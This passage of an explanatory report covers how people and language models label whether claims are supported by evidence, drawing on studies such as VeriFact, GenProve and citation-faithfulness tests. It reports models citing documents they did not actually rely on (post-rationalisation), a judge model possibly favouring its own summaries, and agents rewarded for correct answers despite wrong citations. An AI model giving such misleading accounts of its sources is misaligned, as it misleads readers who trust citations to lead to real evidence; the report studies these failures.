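
Some categories have vague boundaries. Full Fact's volunteers could use "other type of claim" for any sentence they thought was a claim but fitted no other category. The instructions listed examples, such as voting records and definitions. But when Konstantinovskiy and colleagues examined 160 sentences with this label, nearly half fitted none of the subcategories they had in mind.

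Annotators also have trouble deciding when to use a neutral label. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues recorded 20,366 disagreements between "supported" and "neutral" and 10,778 between "refuted" and "neutral", but only 6,248 between "supported" and "refuted". Annotators disagreed more often about whether the evidence settled a claim than about whether it supported or refuted the claim. Most disagreements in *Citing Less Critically* were also about whether a citation was neutral.

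Annotators have more boundaries to disagree about when there are more categories. Full Fact's volunteers would still have had 1,050 disagreements if they had never confused "not a claim" with "other type of claim". Some sentences fit several categories. For example, the volunteers' instructions include a forecast by the Institute for Fiscal Studies that school funding will have fallen by 5%. The intended label is "prediction", but the sentence also contains a quantity and attributes the fall to government policies.

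Annotators who understand the categories can still disagree when a claim is ambiguous. For example, "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in Britain and false in the United States. Rashkin and colleagues describe an answer about an award that Ann Veneman, a former US agriculture secretary, received in 2009. The source refers to the winner only as "she" and "veneman". Three of the five annotators decided that the source did not fully support the answer, presumably because they couldn't be sure it was about the same Veneman.

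Comparisons with models also suggest that many disagreements come from the text. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed with a human coder much less often on texts on which two other human coders disagreed. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers judged 80 claims from model-written reports. They agreed with a model judge on 69% of the claims, or 75% excluding one system whose claims were often unclear.

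Annotators may also miss evidence. Thorne and colleagues had experts search all of Wikipedia for every sentence that bore on a sample of *FEVER* claims. The regular annotators had found 72% of those sentences. The omissions did limited harm because many of the missed sentences were redundant. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, most of them film listings. When the researchers checked 227 examples, they found only four wrong labels. Missed evidence is probably a bigger problem when the relevant passage appears only once in a long document.

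People also have different standards for inference. Two annotators might agree on every number in a trial report but disagree about claim (b), with one accepting it because the subtraction is right and the other rejecting it because "lowered" makes a causal claim. Rashkin and colleagues' experts and annotators also applied different standards. The annotators accepted a sentence about a charity that "mayer" had created as support for an answer about John Mayer, but the experts did not. Rashkin and colleagues attributed most such disagreements to answers and sources that name the same person differently.

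### What helped, and what it cost

Rashkin and colleagues trained their annotators in stages. The annotators first rated 50 to 100 outputs and had to justify every rating in writing. The researchers used these justifications to correct common errors and revise the instructions. They later ruled on difficult cases that the annotators had collected. During the main task, the average time to rate a conversational answer fell from 137 seconds to 73 as the annotators gained experience.

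Training like this needs a stable team and a good deal of the researchers' time. It may also teach annotators a shared convention, which is not quite the same as teaching them to judge the evidence well. This could partly explain why they agreed with each other more than with the experts. Rashkin and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so the benefit of the training is hard to measure.

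Decision rules settle cases that would otherwise depend on personal judgement. Under Metropolitansky and Larson's rules, a claim with one supported part and one refuted part is labelled refuted. If two articles conflict, annotators may prefer the later one when the facts have probably changed, but they may not choose one because its source is more credible. Rules can make annotators more consistent without making the label more informative. For example, *FEVER*'s cautious rule gives "Shakira is Canadian" the same label as a claim that Wikipedia never mentions, even though the sentence calling her Colombian gives readers some reason to doubt that she is Canadian.

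Merging categories raised alpha for the Full Fact labels, but each merger turned some claims into non-claims. One version counted only quantities as claims and left out personal experiences and predictions. Alpha rose from 0.46 to 0.70, but "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility" became a non-claim. The other version also counted causal claims, laws and predictions as claims, and its alpha was 0.53. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues chose this version because fact-checkers didn't want to miss important claims. It still grouped "other type of claim" with the non-claims, so the system could miss a statement about how a politician had voted.

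Of the 6,304 sentences, 1,527 were removed because they had fewer than three labels or no clear majority. A model's score on the remaining sentences will probably overstate how well it does on ordinary television, which includes disputed sentences.

Recording uncertainty identifies difficult claims without forcing annotators to agree, but a single annotator's flag can put a claim in the uncertain group. If five annotators each flagged a random 11% of claims, about 44% would have at least one flag, which is the share that Metropolitansky and Larson found. Requiring two flags would leave more claims in the confident group but would miss some ambiguous claims that only one annotator noticed.

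Metropolitansky and Larson suggest that future datasets also record how the annotators' labels were distributed. Readers can't see from the majority label alone that the answer about Ann Veneman was a close case, in which two of five annotators found full support.

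## How accurately do models label text they are given?

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about hospital patients, nearly two and a half minutes per label. A model can label a statement in seconds. When nearly all the claims have support, its labels can match the clinicians' labels about as often as the clinicians' labels match each other. Models are much less reliable at recognising claims that lack support, and at distinguishing contradicted claims from ones the evidence doesn't address.

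### Classifiers and judges

Researchers mainly use two kinds of model for external labelling. An entailment classifier is a fairly small model trained on pairs of texts. Given a passage and a claim, it returns three probabilities: that the passage entails the claim, that it contradicts it, and that it is neutral. It takes no instructions, so users can't tell it to allow arithmetic or to treat a list as incomplete.

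A model judge is a general-purpose language model that is given written instructions, the claim and usually all the retrieved evidence at once. It writes a verdict, often with a reason.

Suppose the trial report gives the two falls in blood pressure in separate sentences. A classifier that receives one sentence at a time can't confirm claim (b), because neither sentence alone entails a difference of 7 mmHg. A judge receives both figures and can subtract one from the other. But it may rely on what it learned in training to mark claim (c) as supported, even when its instructions forbid this.

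### A comparison on scientific claims

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) compared the two methods on 2,035 claims about research. The classifier was a version of DeBERTa-v3, and the judges were three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each claim, a search program picked the five most relevant sentences from one source document. The classifier received these sentences one at a time, while the judges received them together.

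| Model | Support: precision / recall | Contradict: precision / recall | Not enough evidence: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 classifier | 0.56 / 0.68 | 0.15 / 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.78 / 0.93 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.27 | 0.84 / 0.80 |

Llama and Qwen3 both labelled about 81% of the claims correctly, but Llama found only 39% of the contradicted claims and Qwen3 80%. The overall figures don't show this difference because only 152 of the claims were contradicted. The worst mistake for a reader is probably a "support" label on a claim that the source contradicts. Mistral made this mistake on 57 of the 152 contradicted claims, Llama on 32 and Qwen3 on 2.

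The classifier recognised only 47 of the 1,025 claims that the evidence did not settle. Much of this failure comes from the rule that turned its probabilities into a verdict. The rule weights each sentence's probabilities by the sentence's relevance, adds them up over the five sentences, and ignores the neutral ones:

support share = entailment total / (entailment total + contradiction total)

The verdict is "support" if entailment's share of the non-neutral weighted probability is at least 0.52, and "contradict" if it is 0.48 or less. "Not enough evidence" is possible only between those values. For one claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, but the verdict was "support" because the other 3% split 55 to 45 in favour of entailment. All three judges correctly answered "not enough evidence".

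Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues left out the neutral probabilities so that four irrelevant sentences could not outweigh one relevant sentence, which is a reasonable aim. But they chose the threshold of 0.52 on 166 claims that the evidence either supported or contradicted, so any verdict of "not enough evidence" would have counted as an error. For 61.5% of the unsettled claims that the classifier got wrong, more than 90% of the probability was neutral. A rule that labelled those claims "not enough evidence" would have raised recall on unsettled claims from 5% to about 63%, but would also have mislabelled some supported claims.

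The classifier did much better on *SciFact*, the collection that supplied 448 of the claims, where the evidence always settled the claim. It was right 74% of the time there, compared with 70% to 78% for the judges. All the contradicted claims came from *SciFact* and all the unsettled ones came from *CliniFact*, a collection about clinical trials, so some of the differences between labels may be due to differences between the two collections.

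### VeriFact and the patient record

Chung and colleagues tested a judge on longer documents. When patients leave hospital, a clinician writes a summary of their stay. Chung and colleagues took 100 patients' summaries from a public database of anonymised records and had Llama 3.1 70B write a second summary of each stay from the notes on file. They split all the summaries in two ways, into whole sentences and into single claims.

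VeriFact, their labelling system, also splits the patient's notes into short facts and stores them in a searchable database. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 facts, and Llama 3.1 70B judges the statement against them. The model labels a statement "supported" if the facts fully support it, "not supported" if they contradict it or support only part of it, and "not addressed" if the record doesn't mention it. Three clinicians labelled each statement using the original notes, and the majority label became the standard. Other clinicians settled the 478 cases in which all three disagreed.

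| Statements | Clinicians' agreement with one another | VeriFact's agreement with the final label | The same, with the two negative labels merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| Model-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Clinician-written, single claims | 73.3% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Clinician-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% | 78.5% |

On single claims from model-written text, VeriFact and the clinicians scored almost the same, and on single claims from clinician-written text VeriFact scored worse. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but they compare its 92.7% on sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% on single claims. They also chose VeriFact's settings, the best of 72 combinations, using the same data. This probably matters little, since the best few combinations scored about the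 same.

The first two columns also measure different things. The clinicians' figure is how often two clinicians agreed with each other, so mistakes by either lower it. VeriFact's 88.8% is how often it agreed with the clinicians' majority, and taking a majority removes many individual mistakes. An average clinician would also agree with the majority more often than with a single colleague. If nearly all the disagreements on model-written claims were two against one, 88.5% agreement between pairs means that one clinician dissented on about 17% of the claims, and that the average clinician sided with the majority about 94% of the time. The 94% is somewhat inflated because each clinician's own vote helped to form the majority. Still, it suggests that VeriFact is no better than an average clinician and may be worse.

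*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) offers a fairer comparison. On key facts that clinicians had chosen from hospital cases, a jury of models had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority vote of seven physicians, compared with 0.67 for a single human expert.

VeriFact's results depended heavily on how much of the record the judge received. In the best configuration for model-written claims, agreement was 71% with five retrieved facts, 77% with ten, 85% with 25 and 89% with 50. Agreement was still rising at 50, the most that Chung and colleagues' computers could handle. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore have occurred because the search missed relevant facts.

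The journal version of the study, published in December 2025, reports agreement of up to 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026).

### Where VeriFact goes wrong

VeriFact was good at recognising supported statements, but it tended to choose "not supported" where the clinicians chose "not addressed". In one of the leading configurations, it didn't label any model-written sentences "not addressed".

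Merging the two negative labels raises agreement by 12 to 14 percentage points for clinician-written statements. Many of these statements have no counterpart in the database, because it lacks notes from ordinary wards and outpatient clinics and because clinicians also learn things at the bedside. Merging barely changes agreement for model-written statements, since Llama wrote its summaries from the notes in the database and few statements were absent from them. Agreement of 89% or 93% on model-written statements is therefore weak evidence that VeriFact can recognise a claim with no basis in the record.

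In a sample printed by Chung and colleagues, VeriFact labelled a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, as "not supported", and gave as one reason that the retrieved facts did not mention it. Under the definitions, that is a reason to choose "not addressed", which VeriFact did for a claim about vomiting that the facts did not mention in the same sample. Saeed and Razniewski wrote their rule about silence to prevent the mistake VeriFact made with cardiomyopathy.

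Clinicians also found the negative labels difficult. Pairs of clinicians agreed 34% of the time on model-written claims that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", and 31% of the time on those that at least one had labelled "not addressed". If two of three clinicians agree and the third differs, one of the three possible pairs agrees, which is 33%. So a typical negative label on these claims probably came from one clinician whom the other two outvoted. A model can't be expected to closely match labels that clinicians disagree on this much, but their disagreement doesn't explain why the model's mistakes lean towards "not supported".

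In a clinical summary, a statement that the patient's record does not address may be invented, or it may be new information that belongs in the record. Chung and colleagues warn that agreement could fall towards the lower figures if clinicians edited a model's draft and added things they knew from elsewhere.

### Labels finer than support

Models have more trouble with finer labels, such as the source relations in Zhu and colleagues' test or labels for degrees of certainty. *From Facts to Hypotheses* (Gabryszak, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduced BioRelFact, a set of 1,767 sentences from biomedical abstracts. For each sentence, a model has to label the relation between two highlighted items, such as a drug and a disease, and how firmly the author commits to that relation (epistemic commitment). Biomedical experts supplied the reference labels.

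The collection has five levels of commitment. The table gives an example of each, the number of sentences at that level, and F1 scores (out of 100) for four of the eight models.

| Level | Example | Sentences | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-4o | MedGemma-27B | Qwen3-8B (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Drug treats disease | 832 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Uncommitted | Drug is being studied for disease | 121 | 54.8 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 19.7 |
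| Possible | Drug may help with disease | 51 | 37.3 | 34.2 | 46.3 | 26.2 |
| Counterfact | Drug does not treat disease | 21 | 50.4 | 54.0 | 52.8 | 19.5 |
| Doubtful | Drug is unlikely to benefit disease | 4 | 34.0 | 49.2 | 32.1 | 0.0 |

GPT-OSS-20B had the best overall F1 for commitment, 65.3. Gabryszak and colleagues describe Qwen3-8B as strong for its size, with an overall score of 57.2. But that score comes mostly from plain statements of fact, which make up 81% of the sentences that express a relation. Qwen3-8B scored below 27 on sentences at every other level, which are the ones people would want labelled. The scores for "doubtful" are unreliable because only four sentences had that label.

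A commitment label counts as correct only if the model also names the right relation, so some of the errors come from naming the wrong relation rather than misjudging certainty. Others come from words like "may". In a sentence of the form "GENE activator DRUG may alleviate anxiety", the author states that the drug activates the gene and hedges only about anxiety, but models labelled the relation between drug and gene as "possible". They also labelled "we hypothesize that DRUG reduces DISEASE" as "possible", when the experts had chosen "uncommitted".

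For most models, the best prompts combined definitions of the labels with a few worked examples. But *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in health care, describes a test in which adding examples made GPT-4o worse at scoring the quality of clinical summaries. Anyone using a judge therefore has to test the prompt on the task at hand.

Human scientists wrote all these sentences, so the scores may not hold for text written by a model. Mistakes about what "may" applies to probably carry over, because models write the same constructions. In "The drug, which widens small arteries, may prevent strokes", for example, "may" applies to preventing strokes but not to widening arteries. The labels are less useful on a model's text, however. Scientists generally hedge because their evidence is weak, whereas Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues found only a weak link between how assertive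 GPT-4's explanations sounded and how certain it was. A correct label of "fact" on a model's sentence would therefore show only that the sentence sounds firm, and the reader would still need a support verdict.

### The same claim, a different label

A judge can label the same claim differently when only the presentation of the evidence changes. Chung and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that a patient's confusion resulted from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. Given seven facts in order of relevance, the judge answered "not supported", because doctors had attributed the confusion to infection. Given the same facts in chronological order, it answered "supported" and cited a nurse's note that the patient had taken Ambien.

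The first answer is better because the nurse's note records what the patient took but doesn't state that it caused the confusion. The same problem arises with "lowered" in claim (b).

Chung and colleagues concluded that VeriFact was insensitive to the order of the facts, since no format was clearly better overall. With the best retrieval method and 50 facts, agreement on model-written claims was between 86% and 89% for all three formats. The average can stay stable even when individual labels change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A stable average is enough for a hospital comparing two models, but a doctor reading one summary needs the label on a particular claim to be right.

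Researchers often reduce variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. VeriFact normally used 0.1, and Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues used 0. A low temperature makes a model more likely to repeat its answer to an identical prompt, but the answer can still change when someone reorders the evidence.

Gabryszak and colleagues collected 120 labels for each sentence, using eight models, five prompts and three runs of each combination. For 42% of the sentences, more than 70% of the runs gave the right commitment label, and for 27%, fewer than 30% did. For the other 31%, whether the label was right depended considerably on the run. The published counts combine variation between models, prompts and repeated runs, so they don't show how much comes from repetition alone. For a single important claim, it would be sensible to run the judge several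 times with the evidence in different orders, and to send the claim to a person if the labels differ.

### When the judge also wrote the text

A model may rate its own text too highly, a bias known as self-preference. VeriFact is vulnerable to this bias because Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. The model's parameters were the same at each step, although Chung and colleagues note that the prompts gave it different roles. If the model misread an abbreviation when writing a summary, it could easily make the same mistake when judging the claims.

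Llama also extracted the facts that served as evidence. If it changed "intubated for the procedure" to "intubated for septic shock" during extraction, the mistake would enter the database and appear to confirm the same mistake in the summary. The clinicians could have caught it because they read the original notes. In the printed sample, VeriFact correctly marked the claim that septic shock was the reason for intubation as "not supported".

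Agreement was higher on Llama's summaries than on the clinicians'. Self-preference could produce this difference, but so would the missing notes, so the preprint can't show how large any self-preference was. A better test would give several judges the same Llama-written claims and compare how often each passes claims that clinicians rejected. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) have since released the material for such a test in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, including verdicts from Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 as well as Llama 3.1.

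The judges named in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but the next problem affects even a model that labels accurately.

### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose that 5% of the claims in a long text are unsupported, and that a labeller is right 90% of the time on supported and unsupported claims alike. Among 1,000 claims, the results would be:

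| | Labelled unsupported | Labelled supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 "unsupported" labels, about 32%, are correct. The labeller mislabels the same share of supported and unsupported claims, but there are 19 times as many supported claims. If 30% of the claims were unsupported, 79% of the same labeller's "unsupported" labels would be correct.

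The labels are still useful for deciding what to check. An editor who checks the 140 flagged claims will find 45 of the 50 unsupported ones, and more than 99% of the remaining claims are supported. The labels are much less suitable for deleting claims automatically, because two of every three deletions would remove a supported claim. The labeller could wrongly flag only about one in 190 supported claims if 90% of its warnings were to be right.

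Test scores can hide this problem because test collections often contain many unsupported claims. In Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues' benchmark, the evidence left half the claims unsettled, and 76% of Qwen3's "not enough evidence" labels were correct. But Qwen3 also gave that label to 34% of the supported claims. At the same error rates, a text with 50 unsettled and 950 supported claims would get 48 correct "not enough evidence" labels and about 320 false ones, so only 13% of those labels would be correct. Real text may be easier or harder to label than the benchmark. Ozturk and Aydiner's program for finding contradictions did much worse on a live system's answers than on constructed claims.

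Using two labellers can help or hurt, depending on how their verdicts are combined. *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* describes a system that warns if either of two checks fails. A program checks that document numbers and gene identifiers in a statement appear in the evidence. A model reviews each statement separately, with labels that include "speculation-ok" and "speculation-overreach". Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues' combined system was similarly cautious, accepting a claim as supported only if the classifier and the judge agreed and answering "not enough evidence" whenever they differed. With Qwen3 as the judge, combining them corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overturned 133 right ones, although the classifier's faulty rule caused many of the disagreements.

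Suppose two labellers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. In the example of 1,000 claims, warning when either labeller flags a claim would catch 49 or 50 of the 50 unsupported claims, but only 22% of the warnings would be correct. Warning only when both flag it would catch about 40, and 81% of the warnings would be correct. Two language models often share training data and make the same mistakes, so the gain from requiring both would be smaller in practice.

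## Can a model label its own claims as it writes?

Models can learn to attach source labels and confidence scores to their own sentences, but it is much less clear whether the labels describe how the models arrived at those sentences. An external labeller has only the finished text and the reference evidence. A model labelling its own text could do better if it also had a reliable record of where each claim came from, but tests on open models suggest that it usually lacks one.

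### Telling its own words from the user's

In psychology, "reality monitoring" is the ability to tell whether a memory comes from perception or imagination. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of this ability for six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. In others, it received only the first word and had to make up the second. It then had to identify whether the second word came from the user or from itself.

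When this question came straight after the pair, every model recognised all its own words. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to the word still being immediately available, so the model could look it up instead of remembering how it arose. In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources. In half of these conversations, they also received feedback on whether their answers were right.

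| Condition | Own words identified | User's words identified |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| Feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Average | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Guessing would give about 50% in every cell. The 76.3% mostly reflects a tendency to attribute words to the user. Without feedback, most of the models barely distinguished the two sources. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception and did fairly well.

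The models stated almost the same confidence when they made these mistakes as when they answered correctly. The averages differed by only 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 6. In the shorter conversations, feedback made Llama 3.3 70B slightly better at telling the sources apart, but its confidence then tended to be higher when it was wrong than when it was right.

Ranjan and colleagues left the context length, which limits how much of a conversation the model receives, at their software's default. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs may have been cut from the input, and no model could have identified their source. The task is also far simpler than labelling a trial summary, and it didn't include documents or tool results.

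Still, the results are discouraging for self-labelling. Both sources in this test were at least in the conversation, whereas parametric knowledge never appears in the input. A model can label claim (a) in the trial summary, that 240 patients enrolled, by comparing it with the trial report, but so can an external labeller. The model would need some special access to its own workings to tell claim (c), the textbook fact about small arteries, from claim (d), the guess about strokes.

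### Choosing words to fit the evidence

A model that correctly estimated the strength of its evidence would still have to choose words that match it. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) tested this skill with 150 short stories. In one type of story, a toy is in a red, green or blue box. If the story rules out red and green, the toy "must" be in the blue box, but if it rules out only red, the toy "may" be there. Eight Llama and Qwen models had to choose the right word for each version.

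The four larger models, with 70 to 72 billion parameters, chose correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and the four smaller ones 51% to 72%. A stricter score counts only the cases where a model got both versions of a story right. Qwen2-7B did this 2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it must have chosen the same kind of word almost regardless of the evidence. Models were also less accurate when the right word was "may", so they tended to claim more certainty than the story justified.

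Choosing between "know", "believe" and "doubt" was harder. In these stories, one character moved an object while another was away, and each story came with eight statements to complete. The best model completed 73% of the statements correctly, but no model got all eight right more than 6% of the time.

Li and colleagues did not test people on the stories, but they cite an earlier study in which adults scored 97% to 100% on a similar hidden-object task. The models date from 2024, and at the larger size, the later versions of Qwen and Llama already did much better with "may" and "must" than earlier ones. Newer models may have little trouble with the box stories. In real text, their difficulty is more likely to be judging how strong the evidence is.

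### Citing a document without relying on it

A citation can be correct even if the model did not use the cited document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions: the document was among those the model received, it supports the statement, and it causally affected the statement. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from parametric knowledge and then finds a document to cite.

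The difference matters most when a document contradicts what the model learned in training. Suppose the trial report stated that the drug works by slowing the heart. A model that relied on parametric knowledge instead of the report might still write that the drug widens small arteries, and cite the report for that claim.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents with citations, by having it answer questions using five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the question again. A phrase with no relevant facts around it does not justify a citation, so they counted a citation of the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalisation.

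Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four sets of questions. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

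| Where the researchers planted the words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| a relevant passage the answer had not cited | 57% | 3–15% |
| a passage the answer had cited for something else | 55% | 11–20% |
| a passage unrelated to the question | 12% | 2–11% |

The widely quoted figure of "up to 57%" is therefore the share of planted phrases that received a citation in the most favourable condition, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, about two-thirds of the total, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. The studies also used different models, prompts and phrases, so the gap between their results is hard to explain.

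Khan and Bhuyan show how easily this kind of test can mislead. When they planted words in a passage and counted any citation of it, the citation rate was 79% to 90%. But the rate was 100% without the planted words, because they had chosen only passages that the model was already citing. The figures in the table include only citations for the statement in question, which avoids this mistake.

However, once the planted words are in the passage, a model that cites it is arguably following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check flagged cases by hand. The test also doesn't show that the answer came from parametric knowledge. The model may have learned Ledger's role from the right article both times and then attached the wrong citation. The test does show that matching words can be enough to move a citation, which is a problem for a reader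 who trusts the citation to lead to real evidence.

Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding mainly correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search. But the result makes sense, because an agent that gives the right answer with the wrong citation still earns the full reward.

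### Training a model to name its sources

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, rewarded source labels directly. Their model adds a tag to each sentence as it writes. The tag lists the source sentences that support it, each with a document number, a sentence number and one of three relations taken from *TROVE*: quotation, compression or inference. Suppose the trial report is document 0 and gives the two falls in blood pressure in sentences 12 and 13. The tag for claim (b), that the drug lowered blood pressure by 7 mmHg more than placebo, would be:

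(0, 12, Inference), (0, 13, Inference)

The training data came from an existing collection of questions, documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed the tags, three annotators removed or corrected unusable ones, and three experts checked that the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence and that the relations were right. Wei and colleagues report 12,540 instances for supervised training, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing. These are probably counts of links to source sentences, not of answers, because they also report 22,138 links at an average of 7.64 per answer, which implies only about 2,900 answers.

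The experts revised or discarded answers with unsupported sentences, and Wei and colleagues dropped *TROVE*'s residual category. The model therefore had no label for claims (c) and (d) and no examples of how to mark a sentence without a source, so it learned to choose a source but not to report when it had none.

Training had two stages. In the supervised stage, the model, Qwen3-8B, learned to reproduce the reference answers with their tags. The quantity to minimise was:

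loss = −Σ log p(reference answer | question, documents)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the reference answer, so the loss falls as that answer becomes more likely. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to the same question. A program scored them, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The score had two parts:

R = α × R_sim + β × R_prov

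R_sim rewards answers that resemble the reference answer, R_prov rewards correct tags, and α and β set their weights.

For R_sim, a program finds the closest reference sentence in meaning to each sentence the model wrote:

R_sim = (1/n) × Σ s × L

The sum runs over the n sentences in the model's answer. For each one, s is 1 if the closest reference sentence is similar enough and 0 if not. L is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order.

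R_prov works in the other direction. For each of the M reference sentences, the program finds the closest sentence in the model's answer and compares their tags:

R_prov = (1/M) × Σ g × F1

Again, g is 1 if the two sentences are similar enough and 0 if not. F1 combines the precision and recall of the links, and a link counts as correct only if the document, the sentence and the relation all match. If the model tagged claim (b) with (0, 12, Inference) and (0, 13, Compression), one of its two links would match one of the two reference links, so precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.5.

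### What each part of the training did

GenProve had the highest provenance F1, 51.2 out of 100. It had trained on data from the same collection as the test, whereas the 14 other models had only written instructions and an example. The best of those, GLM-4.5, scored 44.6, although it is more than 40 times larger than GenProve. When Wei and colleagues scored only the choice of documents, GenProve's F1 was 92.4, so most of its errors were in choosing the sentence or the relation.

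They also retrained the model with parts of the method removed. In the table below, BLEU and METEOR measure how closely an answer's wording matches the reference. BLEU falls when an answer adds material that isn't in the reference, while METEOR depends more on how much of the reference the answer covers. The judge is a language model that scores both the text and the tags.

| Version | Provenance F1 | BLEU | METEOR | Judge's score (out of 5) |
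|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with instructions only | 32.5 | 35.6 | 55.4 | 2.25 |
| Supervised training only | 50.5 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 2.62 |
| Both stages, full reward | 51.2 | 42.2 | 59.4 | 3.14 |
| Both stages, without R_sim | 60.3 | 24.6 | 55.0 | 2.71 |
| Both stages, without R_prov | 24.7 | 11.9 | 25.1 | 2.20 |

Supervised training raised F1 by 18 points, and reinforcement learning added only 0.7 points. Wei and colleagues give no margin of error, but their percentages for correctly formatted answers are all consistent with a test set of 658 answers. With a test set that small, a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance.

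The judge's score rose by much more, from 2.62 to 3.14. This may be because it averages five scores: one for the text, one for the tags overall and one for each relation. Compression and inference therefore count as much as quotation, although quotation is far more common in the data. The judge also gives a relation a score of zero if the reference uses it and the answer doesn't. A model that learned to use the rarer labels more often could therefore raise its judge score considerably with little change in F1.

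Removing R_sim produced the best tags but worse answers. One likely reason is that R_prov scores only the sentences that match the reference, so the model could add other sentences without being penalised. This would explain why BLEU fell sharply while METEOR fell much less. Removing R_prov left the model rewarded only for resembling the reference, yet that resemblance collapsed. R_sim averages over the sentences the model writes, so one safe sentence can score as well as a full answer, and the low METEOR score suggests that the answers became very short. Comparing the lengths of the answers would test both explanations.

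Inference remained the hardest relation to label. Human raters scored GenProve's tags at 4.16 out of 5 for quotation, 2.57 for compression and 1.94 for inference. GPT-5's tags scored 3.22, 2.33 and 0.63. Raters had to give zero when an answer omitted a relation that the reference used, so the low scores combine wrong labels with missing ones. But the order is the same as in Zhu and colleagues' tests of labelling finished text, which suggests that models don't recognise an inference much more easily when they write the sentence themselves.

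### Does exact matching reject good labels?

Exact matching almost certainly rejects some good labels. The experts checked that the listed source sentences were enough to support each answer sentence, but not whether other source sentences could also support it. If the enrolment figure appears in both the summary and the methods section of the trial report, a model that cites one gets no credit when the reference cites the other.

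The right relation also depends on the sentence the model wrote. The reference might quote "240 patients enrolled", while the model writes that the trial had fewer than 300 patients. "Inference" would be correct for the model's sentence but would count as wrong under exact matching. The definitions of the relations are inconsistent too. Wei and colleagues count a close paraphrase as quotation in one place but allow only small grammatical changes in another. *TROVE* has the same kind of inconsistency.

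GPT-5's results suggest that this matters in practice. Its F1 was 17.9, the fourth lowest of the 15 models, but human raters gave its tags 3.17 out of 5, the third-highest score. Qwen3-14B had a higher F1 (41.2) but a lower human rating (2.91). GPT-5's wording also differed more from the reference answers than most other models' wording did, which would make its tags harder to match. The raters assessed only 200 examples. They also used the reference answers, so their scores aren't fully independent of them.

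GenProve ranked first on both measures, so exact matching doesn't explain its lead. But a low F1 is weak evidence that a model's tags are wrong. Training used the same matching rule as its reward, which rewarded the model for reproducing the reference's choices even where another choice was just as good. A better reward might give partial credit for the right source sentence with a different relation, or check each link against the document.

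### Training confidence scores for each sentence

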